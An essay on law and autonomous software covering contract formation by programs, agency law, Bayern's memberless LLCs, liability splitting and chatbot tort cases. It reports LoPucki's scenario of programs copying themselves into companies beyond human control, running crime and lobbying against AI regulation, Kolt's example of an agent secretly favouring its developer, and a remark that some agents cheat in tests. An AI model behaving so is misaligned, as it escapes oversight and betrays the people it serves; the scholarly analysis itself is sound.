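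A contract traditionally needs two or more parties, an agreement between them, an intention on both sides to create legal obligations, and an exchange of value. When a seller's computer handles an order for widgets, the buyer and seller can be the parties, and widgets for money is an exchange of value, but agreement and intention are harder to establish. A price quotation usually counts only as an invitation to make an offer, so the buyer's order is the offer and the computer's confirmation is the acceptance. An acceptance has to express somebody's intention to agree. If that intention is the computer's, there was no meeting of minds between the buyer and seller, and if it is the seller's, the seller intended a sale without knowing about it.

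Allen and Widdison considered a third possibility, that the program stores the seller's intention. The owner of a vending machine intends to sell every can at the price on the front, and the machine carries out that intention. But the computer in their example had changed its own formula, so nobody had chosen the price it quoted.

Courts, however, ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the other side's conduct, not what that side privately thought. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in the Material World*, accepted that this test works when a program passes on its user's decision, but thought that it fails when the program makes an offer its user could not have predicted, because the user has then done nothing to suggest agreement. This seems too strong, since putting a program in charge of sales is also conduct, and a stranger can reasonably take it to mean that the user will honour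 the results. Radin (2000) observed that online contracts generally arise between a human and a computer interface, and do not look much like a meeting of two minds.

The choice of theory matters most when the program makes a mistake. Suppose a café owner tells a program to buy one coffee grinder. The program orders a thousand at $200 each from a wholesaler whose own program accepts at once. The bill is $200,000, and somebody has to bear the cost of 999 unwanted grinders.

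### Tool, relaxed intention or person

If courts require a human intention behind each offer and acceptance, the café owner owes nothing. But there might also be no contract if the program had bought a single grinder and worked out the price itself. Allen and Widdison thought this made little commercial sense, because the validity of a sale would depend on how far a program had rewritten itself, and neither side might know or care about that.

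Courts could instead treat the program as a tool, like a telephone, so that anything it sends counts as coming from its user. The café owner then owes $200,000. This is harsh, but the owner chose to use the program and can usually check it more easily than the wholesaler can. An American appeals court reached a similar result in 1972 in *State Farm v. Bockhorst*. A motorist who had let his insurance lapse killed a pedestrian, then sent the insurer a cheque and asked it to reinstate the policy retroactively. The insurer's local agent warned the company about the accident, but the clerks had no way to enter it into the computer. The computer sent the motorist a notice that the policy was in force again, and the court held the insurer to it.

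Allen and Widdison objected that the tool theory is inflexible. If a vending machine drops two drinks for the price of one, the customer can't argue that the owner has decided to give drinks away. Similarly, a wholesaler who suspects that a small café does not want a thousand grinders can easily prevent the loss by asking. A court that treats every message as if it came straight from the user has little room to consider what the wholesaler suspected or that it could have asked.

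Allen and Widdison preferred to relax the requirement of intention. A court would accept the user's general willingness to honour whatever the program agrees to, just as it normally enforces a contract against somebody who signed it without reading it. The café owner would probably still have to pay, but courts already make exceptions for unread contracts and could develop similar ones here. Allen and Widdison thought this was the most likely route in the short term, though they noticed that it stretches the precedent, since people who sign an unread contract at least know that they are making one.

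The last option was to make the program a legal person. Allen and Widdison set aside Solum's argument from self-consciousness, because they wanted to protect the people trading through the computer, and the computer had no stake in the goods. They were more interested in the legal theorist Gunther Teubner's argument that once outsiders deal with an organisation as a single actor, the law comes under pressure to recognise it as one. They thought the same could happen with a program that had a trading strategy and could tell when a bargain was good enough to accept.

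Personhood was also hard to administer. Somebody would have to decide whether the person was the hardware or the software and then keep a register, and traders who were willing to register could more easily sign a master agreement. Personhood wouldn't help the wholesaler much either, because if the program were the buyer, it would owe $200,000 and have no money.

### What legislators chose

American legislators adopted something close to the tool theory. In 1999 the national body that drafts model laws for the states approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act covers automated contracts. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, in force in March 2026, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed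 the electronic agents' actions". A program and an individual can also form one.

The Act does this without making the program a person. Its definition of a person covers individuals, companies and government bodies, while an "electronic agent" is only a program or other automated means that somebody uses. In their official commentary, the drafters resolve the puzzle about intention in one sentence, by locating the intention in the programming and use of the machine.

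The same commentary quotes a passage from Allen and Widdison's article about computers that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. The commentary says that if such machines appeared, courts could interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. The drafters clearly knew the article, but they borrowed its account of the technology without adopting its suggestion of personhood.

Under the Act, the order for a thousand grinders is the café owner's order. The Act lets individuals undo a mistake they make while dealing with someone else's program if the program gave them no chance to correct it, they report it promptly and they have not benefited. This rule would help a person who typed 1,000 instead of 1 on the wholesaler's website, but not the café owner, whose own program made the error. Unless the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the Act leaves the owner's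 case to the ordinary law of mistake.

Kerr thought that laws of this kind gave programs unlimited power to bind their users. He imagined a factory's purchasing program that has to balance low stocks against scarce warehouse space and a preference for certain suppliers. Sooner or later it will make an offer that follows logically from its priorities but that no manager would have wanted, and a supplier who knows this may quickly accept it. Kerr argued that the factory could not plead mistake, because the law would treat the offer as the factory's own.

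This doesn't quite follow. If the café owner had personally typed three extra zeros, a wholesaler who knew it was a slip could not normally enforce the order. The law can treat the program's message as the owner's without leaving the owner worse off than if they had typed it. Kerr's objection is stronger when there was no slip, for example if the program ordered a thousand grinders because the discount was good. It is then unclear what the mistake was or who made it.

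In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose mistake counts when programs make a contract. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The defence was that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and believed, because the programs only followed their programmers' instructions. The defence failed because the programmer had not known that anybody would be mistaken about the price. This method works well as long as a person wrote the rule that produced the deal.

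### Human agents

Kerr's own solution came from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Computer scientists use "agent" loosely for a program that works without supervision, but in law an agent is someone who can change the legal position of another person, the principal. Kerr pointed out that agents do not need the capacity to make contracts for themselves. A child, for instance, can make a contract on behalf of an adult. A statute could therefore apply agency law to programs without making them persons.

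The principal has to honour a deal if the agent had authority to make it. Actual authority covers what the principal agreed to, and apparent authority covers what the principal led outsiders to believe was authorised. The café owner agreed to one grinder, so the wholesaler can demand payment for a thousand only if the owner made such an order look authorised, for example by opening a trade account with a very high limit. If the price of grinders doubled the next day, the owner could still choose to adopt the order, which lawyers call ratification. A principal cannot ratify a deal if the agent concealed the principal's existence, and Kerr hoped that this rule would encourage businesses to disclose that they were using a program.

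Other scholars reached similar conclusions. New America's *Smart Rules for Smart Contracts* describes Lauren Henry Scholz's proposal to apply agency principles to contracts made by algorithms. Samir Chopra and Laurence White developed the idea most fully in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), where they argued that a program could be its user's legal agent with or without legal personhood. They separated errors by cause. The café owner might have set a bad rule, the program might have malfunctioned, or the program might have used its discretion and misjudged what the owner would want. The cause matters because it helps show who could have avoided the loss most cheaply.

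The comparison with a human agent fails when the program exceeds its authority. A human who does this usually has to compensate the outsider, but a program has no money to pay with. If the café owner is not liable, the wholesaler bears the loss and may already have shipped the grinders.

### Employees and slaves

In *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (1992), Leon Wein wrote about firms that give unattended machines work people used to do, and he wanted the law to judge the machine by the role it had taken over. Allen and Widdison summarise him as arguing that such machines should be liable independently of their human masters. If a human purchasing clerk had ordered the thousand grinders, the wholesaler would ask whether clerks in that position normally place such orders. On Wein's approach, it could ask the same about the program.

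Wein found support in *Bockhorst*, which he read as holding that the insurer's computer was a competent agent. Allen and Widdison checked the judgment and found that the court had not held this and had attributed every relevant decision to the insurer's staff. The comparison also has a practical weakness. Outsiders can guess a clerk's powers because they have dealt with many clerks, but the same AI system may book a table in the morning and negotiate a lease in the afternoon. Until businesses develop settled habits about what such systems may do, the wholesaler can infer very little from the system's role.

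Wein and Kerr also compared programs to Roman slaves, who conducted much of Rome's commerce although they were not persons under its civil law. Kerr explains that a slave's contract could bind an outsider to the slave's master, but it bound the master only if he had authorised it beforehand. A master could therefore send a slave out to bargain and then honour only the deals he liked. Roman magistrates reduced this unfairness by allowing outsiders to sue the master for up to the value of the *peculium*, a fund he let the slave manage.

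Kerr mentions the *peculium* only in a footnote. Ugo Pagallo gave it a much larger role in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), where he proposed a digital version. A user would set aside a sum for a trading program, and outsiders could claim only that sum. If the café owner set aside $5,000, that would be the most the owner could lose, and a wholesaler who could see the size of the fund would not ship $200,000 worth of grinders. A spending limit on a payment card offers less protection, because it may block a payment but does not cancel a debt.

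The fund does not require personhood either, since a statute could cap the user's liability. A trader can already get much the same protection by setting up a company to do the buying, and some scholars later proposed companies run entirely by software. Insurance is another possibility. In 1996 Karnow suggested a "Turing Registry", in which developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium that rose with its intelligence. Kerr thought the registry too expensive when nobody yet knew how often programs would make unintended contracts.

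The analogy between software and a slave with a *peculium* fails on motive. A slave had a reason to be careful with the fund because he could hope to buy his freedom with what he saved, whereas a program has no such reason unless its developers have somehow trained it to be careful. Slaves were also human beings whom the law wronged by treating them as property. The Roman rules are useful for deciding how to divide a loss, but they would be a bad guide to the treatment of a machine that had interests of its own.

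### Chatbots and AI agents

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, gave an early ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. While booking a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly answered that Moffatt could apply for the discount after travelling. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

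In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Low 2024). People often describe this as the case in which an airline claimed that its chatbot was a legal person, but that was the tribunal's interpretation of Air Canada's argument.

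The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the claim was about bad information, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Moffatt had treated the chatbot as a source of answers in its own right, but this social habit did not move the tribunal at all towards recognising it as a legal person.

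Allen and Widdison also forecast that, in the longer term, traders would come to treat computers as persons and the law would eventually follow. AI agents can now compare offers, bargain and decide when to accept, as the forecast anticipated. Yet Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law classes AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on the matter. They expect this to cause serious trouble with some future systems, but think courts may be able to manage today's liability disputes. Allen and Widdison's own argument about cost may explain why their forecast failed, since traders had no commercial need for the program to be a person once section 14 had made automated deals enforceable.

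Kerr assumed that users would program their agents, so instructions would never be ambiguous. But people now instruct AI agents in ordinary sentences. If the café owner writes "get grinders for the new branches", it is debatable whether the agent has authority to buy ten. Courts have long experience of vague instructions to human agents, so the agency analogy is more useful now than it was in 1999.

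The confirmation screen, however, is less useful now. The Uniform Act encourages sellers to show one so that people can catch their own mistakes. An AI agent that has decided to buy a thousand grinders will probably click "confirm" as well, and the wholesaler can then say that it offered a chance to correct the order. The approach in *Quoine* is also harder to apply, because nobody wrote a rule about how many grinders to buy. The model's developer had never heard of the café, and the owner wrote only one sentence. A court could ask what the owner knew when starting the agent and what the wholesaler had reason to suspect, but two programs may complete the deal before either human knows about it.

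Kerr borrowed only the part of agency law that protects outsiders, and left out the duties that agents owe their principals, since a program could not have duties. Noam Kolt returns to the relationship between agent and principal in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Any agent may know more than its principal and use its discretion badly, or serve somebody else. For example, the café owner's agent might favour a wholesaler that pays the agent's developer, and the owner might never find out. Principals usually protect themselves by paying for good results, watching the agent and punishing disloyalty. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret. He argues for making AI agents' activities more visible and for liability rules suited to such agents.

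*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when users tell them to. Kerr had found it odd to imagine a legal person with duties but no rights. Gray's objection to placing duties on things is weaker now, because an AI agent can read a statute and apply it to its task. But some agents cheat in tests, which shows that an agent able to state a rule won't necessarily follow it. When an agent breaks the law, a court will still need a human or a company to pay the fine.

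The proposal is more promising for fraud or price-fixing than for ordinary mistakes. Ordering a thousand coffee grinders is legal, so an agent could obey every law and still leave the café owner and the wholesaler arguing over the bill.

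## Arguments from company statutes: a company with no human members

Companies already have most of the powers that contract lawyers had considered giving to programs. The limited liability company (LLC) is a common American form of company whose owners, called members, normally do not have to pay its debts. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued from 2014 onwards that existing statutes let a program run an LLC with no human members. If he is right, software can have the practical powers of a legal person without a court or legislature deciding that it deserves them.

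Bayern came to the idea through Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he imagined a program that sells data storage for bitcoins, pays for its own computing, and later runs vending machines by hiring people to fill them. With no owner expecting a profit, it might charge less than its competitors. But a program with no legal status can't sign a lease or sue a customer, so a responsible designer would want to give it a company to act through. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had suggested something similar in 1986, a corporation that buys back all its own shares, leaving it with no owners.

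### How the last human leaves

Suppose the designer of the vending-machine program follows the four steps in Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). She registers an LLC with herself as the only member. She adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs a company's internal affairs, under which the company does whatever the program decides. She transfers the program and the machines to the company, then resigns as a member.

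The second step relies on a principle from Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), that a binding agreement can give legal effect to the output of any process a court can observe. For example, Bayern (2019) pointed out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that software already calculates some business owners' pay by formulas that no human understands in detail, and the result is enforceable if the operating agreement makes it so.

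Under this arrangement, the program is still the property of the company it runs, and the company is the legal person. Bayern claimed only that the program could in effect own things, make contracts and sue, and he left constitutional rights aside. The program does not have to be intelligent, either. Solum's machine trustee needed sound judgment, but an operating agreement can give control to a few lines of code. Bayern thought this was an advantage, because the law would lag behind the technology if it waited for philosophers to agree on how much intelligence something needs to count as a person.

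The designer's resignation is the difficult step because it leaves the company with no members. Section 701(a)(3) of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the model for LLC laws in more than twenty states, dissolves a company after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Section 110(c) lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The 90-day rule is not on the list, so Bayern concluded that the agreement could extend the period or abolish it. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Bayern needed only one state to accept this reading, because American courts decide a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was registered.

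If a state dissolved companies that had no members, the designer could set up two companies, make each a member of the other, and then resign from both. Each company would still have one member, but no human would belong to either. Corporation statutes often stop shares held in this circular way from voting, but Bayern found no similar rule for LLCs.

A company can also have human members who are powerless. Bayern imagined paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to join a company whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty would receive a little more for promising always to vote no. At most 980 could then vote for a change, so the program would stay in control.

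### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would reject Bayern's literal reading of the statutes as absurd. As Bayern reports the argument, Scherer relied heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would cease to be an LLC. The statutes also refer throughout to members and managers, as if somebody will always be there to run the company.

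Bayern had good answers to objections based on the statutes' wording. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a clause about companies with no members is plainly such a context. Virginia's statute provides for companies that begin without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. The uniform act's drafters added a comment in 2013 that its dissolution rules are defaults, except those on dissolution by a court or a state agency.

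Bayern's argument is weaker on the purpose of the clauses. His example of an ordinary memberless company is a family LLC whose surviving parent has died, leaving the children thirty days to decide whether to take over. Lawyers also register "shelf" companies without members and keep them until a client needs one. In both examples, the lack of members is meant to be temporary. A legislature that allowed for a gap between members may not have meant to let a company trade forever without any. A judge could accept an agreement that extends the gap to a year and reject one that extends it to a thousand years, although Bayern is right that the statutes don't help decide how long is too long.

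Bayern also asked who would bring the case. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company. A court would have little reason to undo the sale, because the neighbours have lost nothing and the seller got her price. Someone the company had injured but could not pay would have a much better reason to sue, and would want the judge to hold a human behind the company liable. Bayern accepts that a designer who releases a dangerous program probably remains liable for her own negligence, because an LLC protects its members only from liability for what the company does.

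Even a defeat in court would not end the company at once. A dissolved company continues to exist while somebody pays its debts and sells its assets. Bayern points out that this can take years and that the program could do the work. During that time, the program could run the company only to close it down.

The arrangement in which two companies own each other is harder to attack, since each has a member. Bayern read one of Scherer's earlier blog posts as accepting that practical alternatives like this would work.

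### Competition for registrations

Bayern thought legislatures could easily amend the statutes if they disliked the result. The company-law scholar Lynn LoPucki disagreed. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he considered the memberless LLC questionable but accepted the pair of companies, and thought ordinary corporations would also work. To test this, he registered a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, with a provision that an LLC would manage it in place of a board of directors. Delaware granted the charter and accepted an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing.

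*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues the opposite about corporations, saying their managers must be human, but agrees that another legal person may manage an LLC. LoPucki's test does not settle the disagreement, because a registry does not rule on whether an arrangement is valid by accepting a form. He had also set up the corporation himself, so the test did not show that a corporation could do without humans altogether.

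LoPucki's main argument was that states have a financial reason not to ban companies run by programs. States sell company registrations, and Delaware earned more than a quarter of its revenue this way in 2005. A founder can register a company in one state and trade in all the others under the first state's company law. If one state banned companies run by programs, founders would register elsewhere, existing companies could move, and the state would lose fees.

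A ban would also be hard to enforce, because officials often do not know who controls a company. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries that set up companies for clients. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. He had little hope for a disclosure bill then before Congress, and cited an estimate that an earlier version had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. LoPucki's claim that reform was almost impossible therefore seems too strong, though he seems to have been right that it would be hard to sustain.

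### The danger LoPucki saw

Bayern saw few drawbacks in memberless companies, because one cooperative human can already let a program run an ordinary company. LoPucki replied that even a human who rarely intervenes makes a difference. Almost any human would stop short of complete ruthlessness, and the police can threaten a human with prison. A human is also hard to copy, whereas a program can put a copy of itself in charge of a new company for as little as $70. If ten governments were each 90% likely to ban such companies, a program registered in all ten would survive in one on average.

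He expected these companies to be most successful in crime, where it helps most to have nobody who can be arrested, and repeated a suggestion that one might match assassins with customers. A criminal program could hold bitcoins without a company, but it would need one to rent an office, open a bank account or sue. American companies are also allowed to spend money on elections, so programs might use them to help defeat laws meant to control programs.

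LoPucki thought that programs that had beaten people at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* were nearly able to run businesses. This was a poor inference, because a Go program cannot do ordinary business tasks such as reading a letter from a landlord. Bayern was more cautious in 2014, when he wrote that software probably would not know what to do if somebody sued it. Today's AI agents can read a legal complaint, search for a lawyer and draft instructions, but they are not reliable enough to assume they would meet every deadline.

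Language models also depend on people in a way that neither scholar considered. Many run only on their developer's computers, and the developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the model, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. A company controlled by that model would have had nobody to choose a replacement, unless its operating agreement provided for one. A model that anyone can download avoids this problem as long as the company can pay for computers to run it. The agreement would still have to specify which version of the model decides, on what instructions, and which of its outputs counts as a decision, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

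### Code in company law since 2018

Reyes (2021) describes how several states have changed their company law to accommodate businesses run by code. Vermont allows an LLC to arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology" (a blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly). Bayern cited this law as evidence that legislators were moving toward his position. Wyoming has a law for decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose participants typically pool digital assets and make decisions through programs on a blockchain. According to LexBlog, the Wyoming law supplements the ordinary LLC statute and covers voting and the withdrawal of members, and the governor signed amendments to it in March 2022.

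These laws help with Bayern's second step, binding a company to a program's output. They help much less with the last step, removing the company's members, because a company can use code to count its members' votes and still have members.

Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes students and teachers exploring whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold its own membership interest. In Bayern's scheme, by contrast, the program never becomes a member. Under the uniform act, a member must be a legal person, so an AI would need legal personhood before it could join. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses the laws Idaho and Utah have passed against AI personhood, though in Bayern's scheme the legal person is the company, not the AI.

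LoPucki (2018), in the newspaper article *Algorithmic entities*, reported a "consensus" among legal scholars that anyone can lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. That was too strong, since his own law review article of the same title cited Scherer's objections. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) was more careful, warning in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* that AI-run companies would harm human dignity if courts upheld the method.

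That condition matters because Bayern was arguing from the text of statutes. A close reading can show that no clause forbids the arrangement, as Bayern did at least for the pair of companies, but it cannot show that a judge will honour it when an injured person is in court and the company has no money. His 2019 reply to Scherer cites no ruling on a company set up this way. Bayern's *In the Company of Robots* (2021) nevertheless presents the memberless company as working under existing law.

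### Many small companies, one model

Limited liability can change who pays for an AI's mistakes even when the company still has an owner. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. If the owner must pay for all of it, the risk costs the owner $10,000 on average. If the agent belongs to a company with $10,000 in capital and liability stops there, the owner's average cost is $100. A $2,000 safety check that removed the risk would be well worth having, but the owner would lose money by paying for it.

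Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analysed this problem in a 2026 paper, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Ordinary companies create the same temptation, but Zucca argues that AI makes it worse because an owner can split the work among many thinly funded companies at almost no cost. Minimum capital requirements for each company then become ineffective. Many of these companies may also run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm in all of them at once.

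A larger version of the example shows both effects. An owner has $1,000,000 in total capital and 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The total harm averages $1,000,000 however the owner organises the business, but the average amount the owner pays varies greatly with that choice.

| How the owner holds the capital | Agents fail independently | One shared defect makes all fail together |
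|---|---|---|
| One company with $1,000,000 | about $634,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 companies with $10,000 each | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If the agents fail independently, there is about a 74% chance that no more than one of them fails, in which case a single company can pay for all the harm. Splitting it into 100 companies with the same total capital cuts the owner's average payment by more than 98%. If the agents share a defect, a single company is no better than 100, because either way there is a 1% chance of $100,000,000 in harm and only $1,000,000 to pay for it.

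Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive therefore matters most, since only the developer can repair a defect in the model. He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells the risk to investors. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who never agreed to invest and cannot set a price. Lenders in such deals must keep at least 5% of the risk to give them a reason to lend carefully. Zucca argues that an AI developer would have to bear nearly all the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay, and all the harm from the model's defects if nobody can observe its safety work.

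Capital rules borrowed from insurance would not be enough. Some of these rules require an insurer to hold enough money to have a 99.5% chance of surviving. If a shared failure had a 0.4% chance, a company could meet that standard without setting aside anything for it. A developer that halved the chance would gain nothing under the rule, because the required capital would stay the same.

Zucca proposes adding together the liabilities of all companies under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models, and requiring developers to hold capital to cover that liability. The first measure would deal with an owner who splits a business to avoid paying, and courts already disregard the separation between companies in some cases of abuse. But adding liabilities together would do little about companies like Bayern's, which have no owner with other money. If nobody owned the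 100 companies in the example, their combined capital would still be only $1,000,000, and the victims of a shared defect would have to recover the other $99,000,000 from the model's developer.

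## Descriptions of real robots: bodies, unpredictable behaviour and liability for harm

Those victims would have to sue the developer over what its software did, and for decades American law made such suits hard to win. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expected robots to change this because robots can injure people. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he wanted to argue from machines that existed or soon would. He promised not to refer to HAL or C-3PO, and wrote about driverless cars, surgical robots, military drones and a robot butler trying to separate the halves of an Oreo.

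Calo thought that embodiment, emergence and social valence set robots apart from earlier technology. Embodiment was his term for a robot's physical presence and capacity to do physical harm, emergence for useful behaviour that its makers could not fully predict, and social valence for people's tendency to respond to robots as living agents.

### Why software companies rarely paid

A person who has lost only money usually can't recover it by suing for negligence. Lawyers call this the economic loss rule, and American courts applied it to computers early on. In 1994, for example, a federal appeals court used it to bar a claim against IBM for lost data. Calo writes that you probably wouldn't even think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and lost your manuscript.

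Software makers also escaped strict liability for defective products. Under that rule, someone injured by an exploding kettle has to prove only that the kettle was defective, not that the manufacturer was careless. But courts generally treat only tangible things as products. An encyclopedia that is wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous does not count as a defective product, because the error is in the information rather than the physical book. Calo, drawing on an essay by Nora Freeman Engstrom, applied this to 3D printing. If you buy a design for a toothbrush, print it at home, and it cuts your gums, you may have no product claim against anybody, because no shop sold you the toothbrush and the designer sold you only code.

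In 1996 Congress added a further protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an internet platform is not the publisher of what its users post. Facebook is therefore not liable when one user defrauds another through its service.

Calo saw all this as a bargain that protected a young industry, and thought people had tolerated it because only information was at stake. He expected robots to upset the bargain because they can physically injure people. The economic loss rule does not apply to physical injuries, and courts had already let people sue when faulty software hurt them. He thought Congress would also find it harder to justify an immunity like Section 230, which rests partly on free speech. His footnote on this point said that more speech may remedy bad speech, but that the same reasoning does not extend to physical harms such as arson.

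A bullet can already cause physical harm from a distance, and he did not claim that this kind of harm was new. A robot differs from a bullet because it runs on code, which may have many authors and interacts with other code and with whatever the robot's sensors pick up. Two robots that look identical can behave quite differently, so nobody can tell what a robot will do by looking at it.

### Informing and acting

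Calo defined a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. He counted a machine as acting only if it changes its surroundings directly, not "merely by providing information in an intelligible format". A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act, so it is not a robot. Neither is a remote-controlled car, because a human does the processing.

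Calo knew that the line between display and force was blurred. Flashing lights on a screen can cause an epileptic fit, and speaking can itself be an act, as when people agree to an oral contract. One of his colleagues dropped and broke a phone because an exterminator's advertisement made a spider seem to run across it. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, shouting "snake" on a hiking trail to frighten somebody counts as an assault. Calo thought that courts might have to reconsider where to draw the line.

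Calo's borderline case was a room with a projected image of a person that appears to walk around and can talk with visitors. The program behind the image also has a line of credit and can order takeaway food. He thought it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that this system acts on the world.

The projector matters very little in this example. Dinner arrives because the program can spend money, and it would still arrive if the room were empty and dark. An AI agent with a payment card and access to a delivery website can do the same, so by Calo's own reasoning it acts, although it has neither a body nor an image of one. His line between informing and acting then separates two uses of the same language model, which informs when it only answers questions and acts once somebody connects it to tools.

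Calo left human-level machines out of his article because little in the literature gave him confidence that AI would "approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future". He cited Searle's argument and the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that AI might never overcome the frame problem. If machines did become conscious, he thought, they would raise problems of a different order, such as whether one that can copy itself should get a vote. He expected machines with modest abilities to have large legal consequences, and contrasted this with the economist Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that computers would do almost everything people can do without changing society very much.

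Calo was right that modest machines would strain the law, but his forecast about intelligence has not held up well. AI agents now do much of the work of a skilled programmer, and most of them have no body. If he had expected this, he might have given less attention to machines that move.

### Programmable things

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied within months in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He admired Calo's account of the legal problems but denied that technologies have essential qualities, because what seems essential depends on how people are using a technology at the time. Thirty years earlier, he wrote, people might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In 1991 the internet seemed essentially about crossing borders and staying anonymous. By 1999 it was clear that governments could control much of the traffic and users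 were less anonymous than they had thought.

Balkin applied the same argument to physical harm. In his view, lawyers notice that robots can break bones because American judges and legislators had already limited liability for other kinds of harm. With a different legal history, they would have focused on some other feature. *Servers and Waiters* (2018), by Ignacio Cofone, then a research fellow at New York University, extended this point by noting that most civil law countries do not treat economic and physical harm differently in this way. Cofone imagined that Congress passed a tax on metal. Lawyers would then care which robots contained metal, but they would learn nothing from this about how the law should treat robots in general.

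Balkin also thought that robots are dangerous because people can program them and because they respond to their surroundings, not because they have bodies. Computers have always had bodies, and a dropped laptop can break your toe. Software that locks gates or trades shares is just as programmable and responsive as a robot. Such programs can "threaten, entertain, copy, defame, defraud, warn, console, or seduce", and Balkin thought it would be misleading to classify all of this as physical effects. He expected the boundary between robots and AI to blur.

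Balkin's forecast was better than Calo's here. A company can now use one language model to answer customers, run a browser or control a machine, and the legal risk depends on what the company has connected it to. But if Balkin is right that nothing about a technology is essential, describing today's machines gives a legislator little idea of what to prepare for. Calo's descriptions were useful in a more limited way, because they let him go through existing rules one at a time and find those that would be hard to apply to a driverless car. He could not have predicted from any description of the robots of 2015 that a wrongful death case involving talking software would reach the courts within ten years.

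### A chatbot as a defective product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included defective design, negligence and failure to warn of the app's dangers.

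The app had no body and, in Calo's terms, only provided information. But a death is a physical harm, so the economic loss rule did not bar Garcia's claim. Section 230 was also little help to the defence, because it protects a company from liability for information that somebody else provides, and the company's own model generated the characters' sentences. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

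The company argued that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the product claims to continue so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained, for instance, that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. These complaints concern the app's design and would make sense even if nobody objected to any particular sentence. The judge could therefore allow them without rejecting the rule about the mushroom encyclopedia. The distinction will be harder to apply to a complaint that the model itself was badly trained, because training determines what the characters say.

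Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words because users have a right to receive speech. The judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained to her satisfaction why words strung together by a language model should count. She left that question open, though some people took her decision as a ruling that chatbots have no right to free speech. The company had claimed rights for itself and its users, not for the chatbot.

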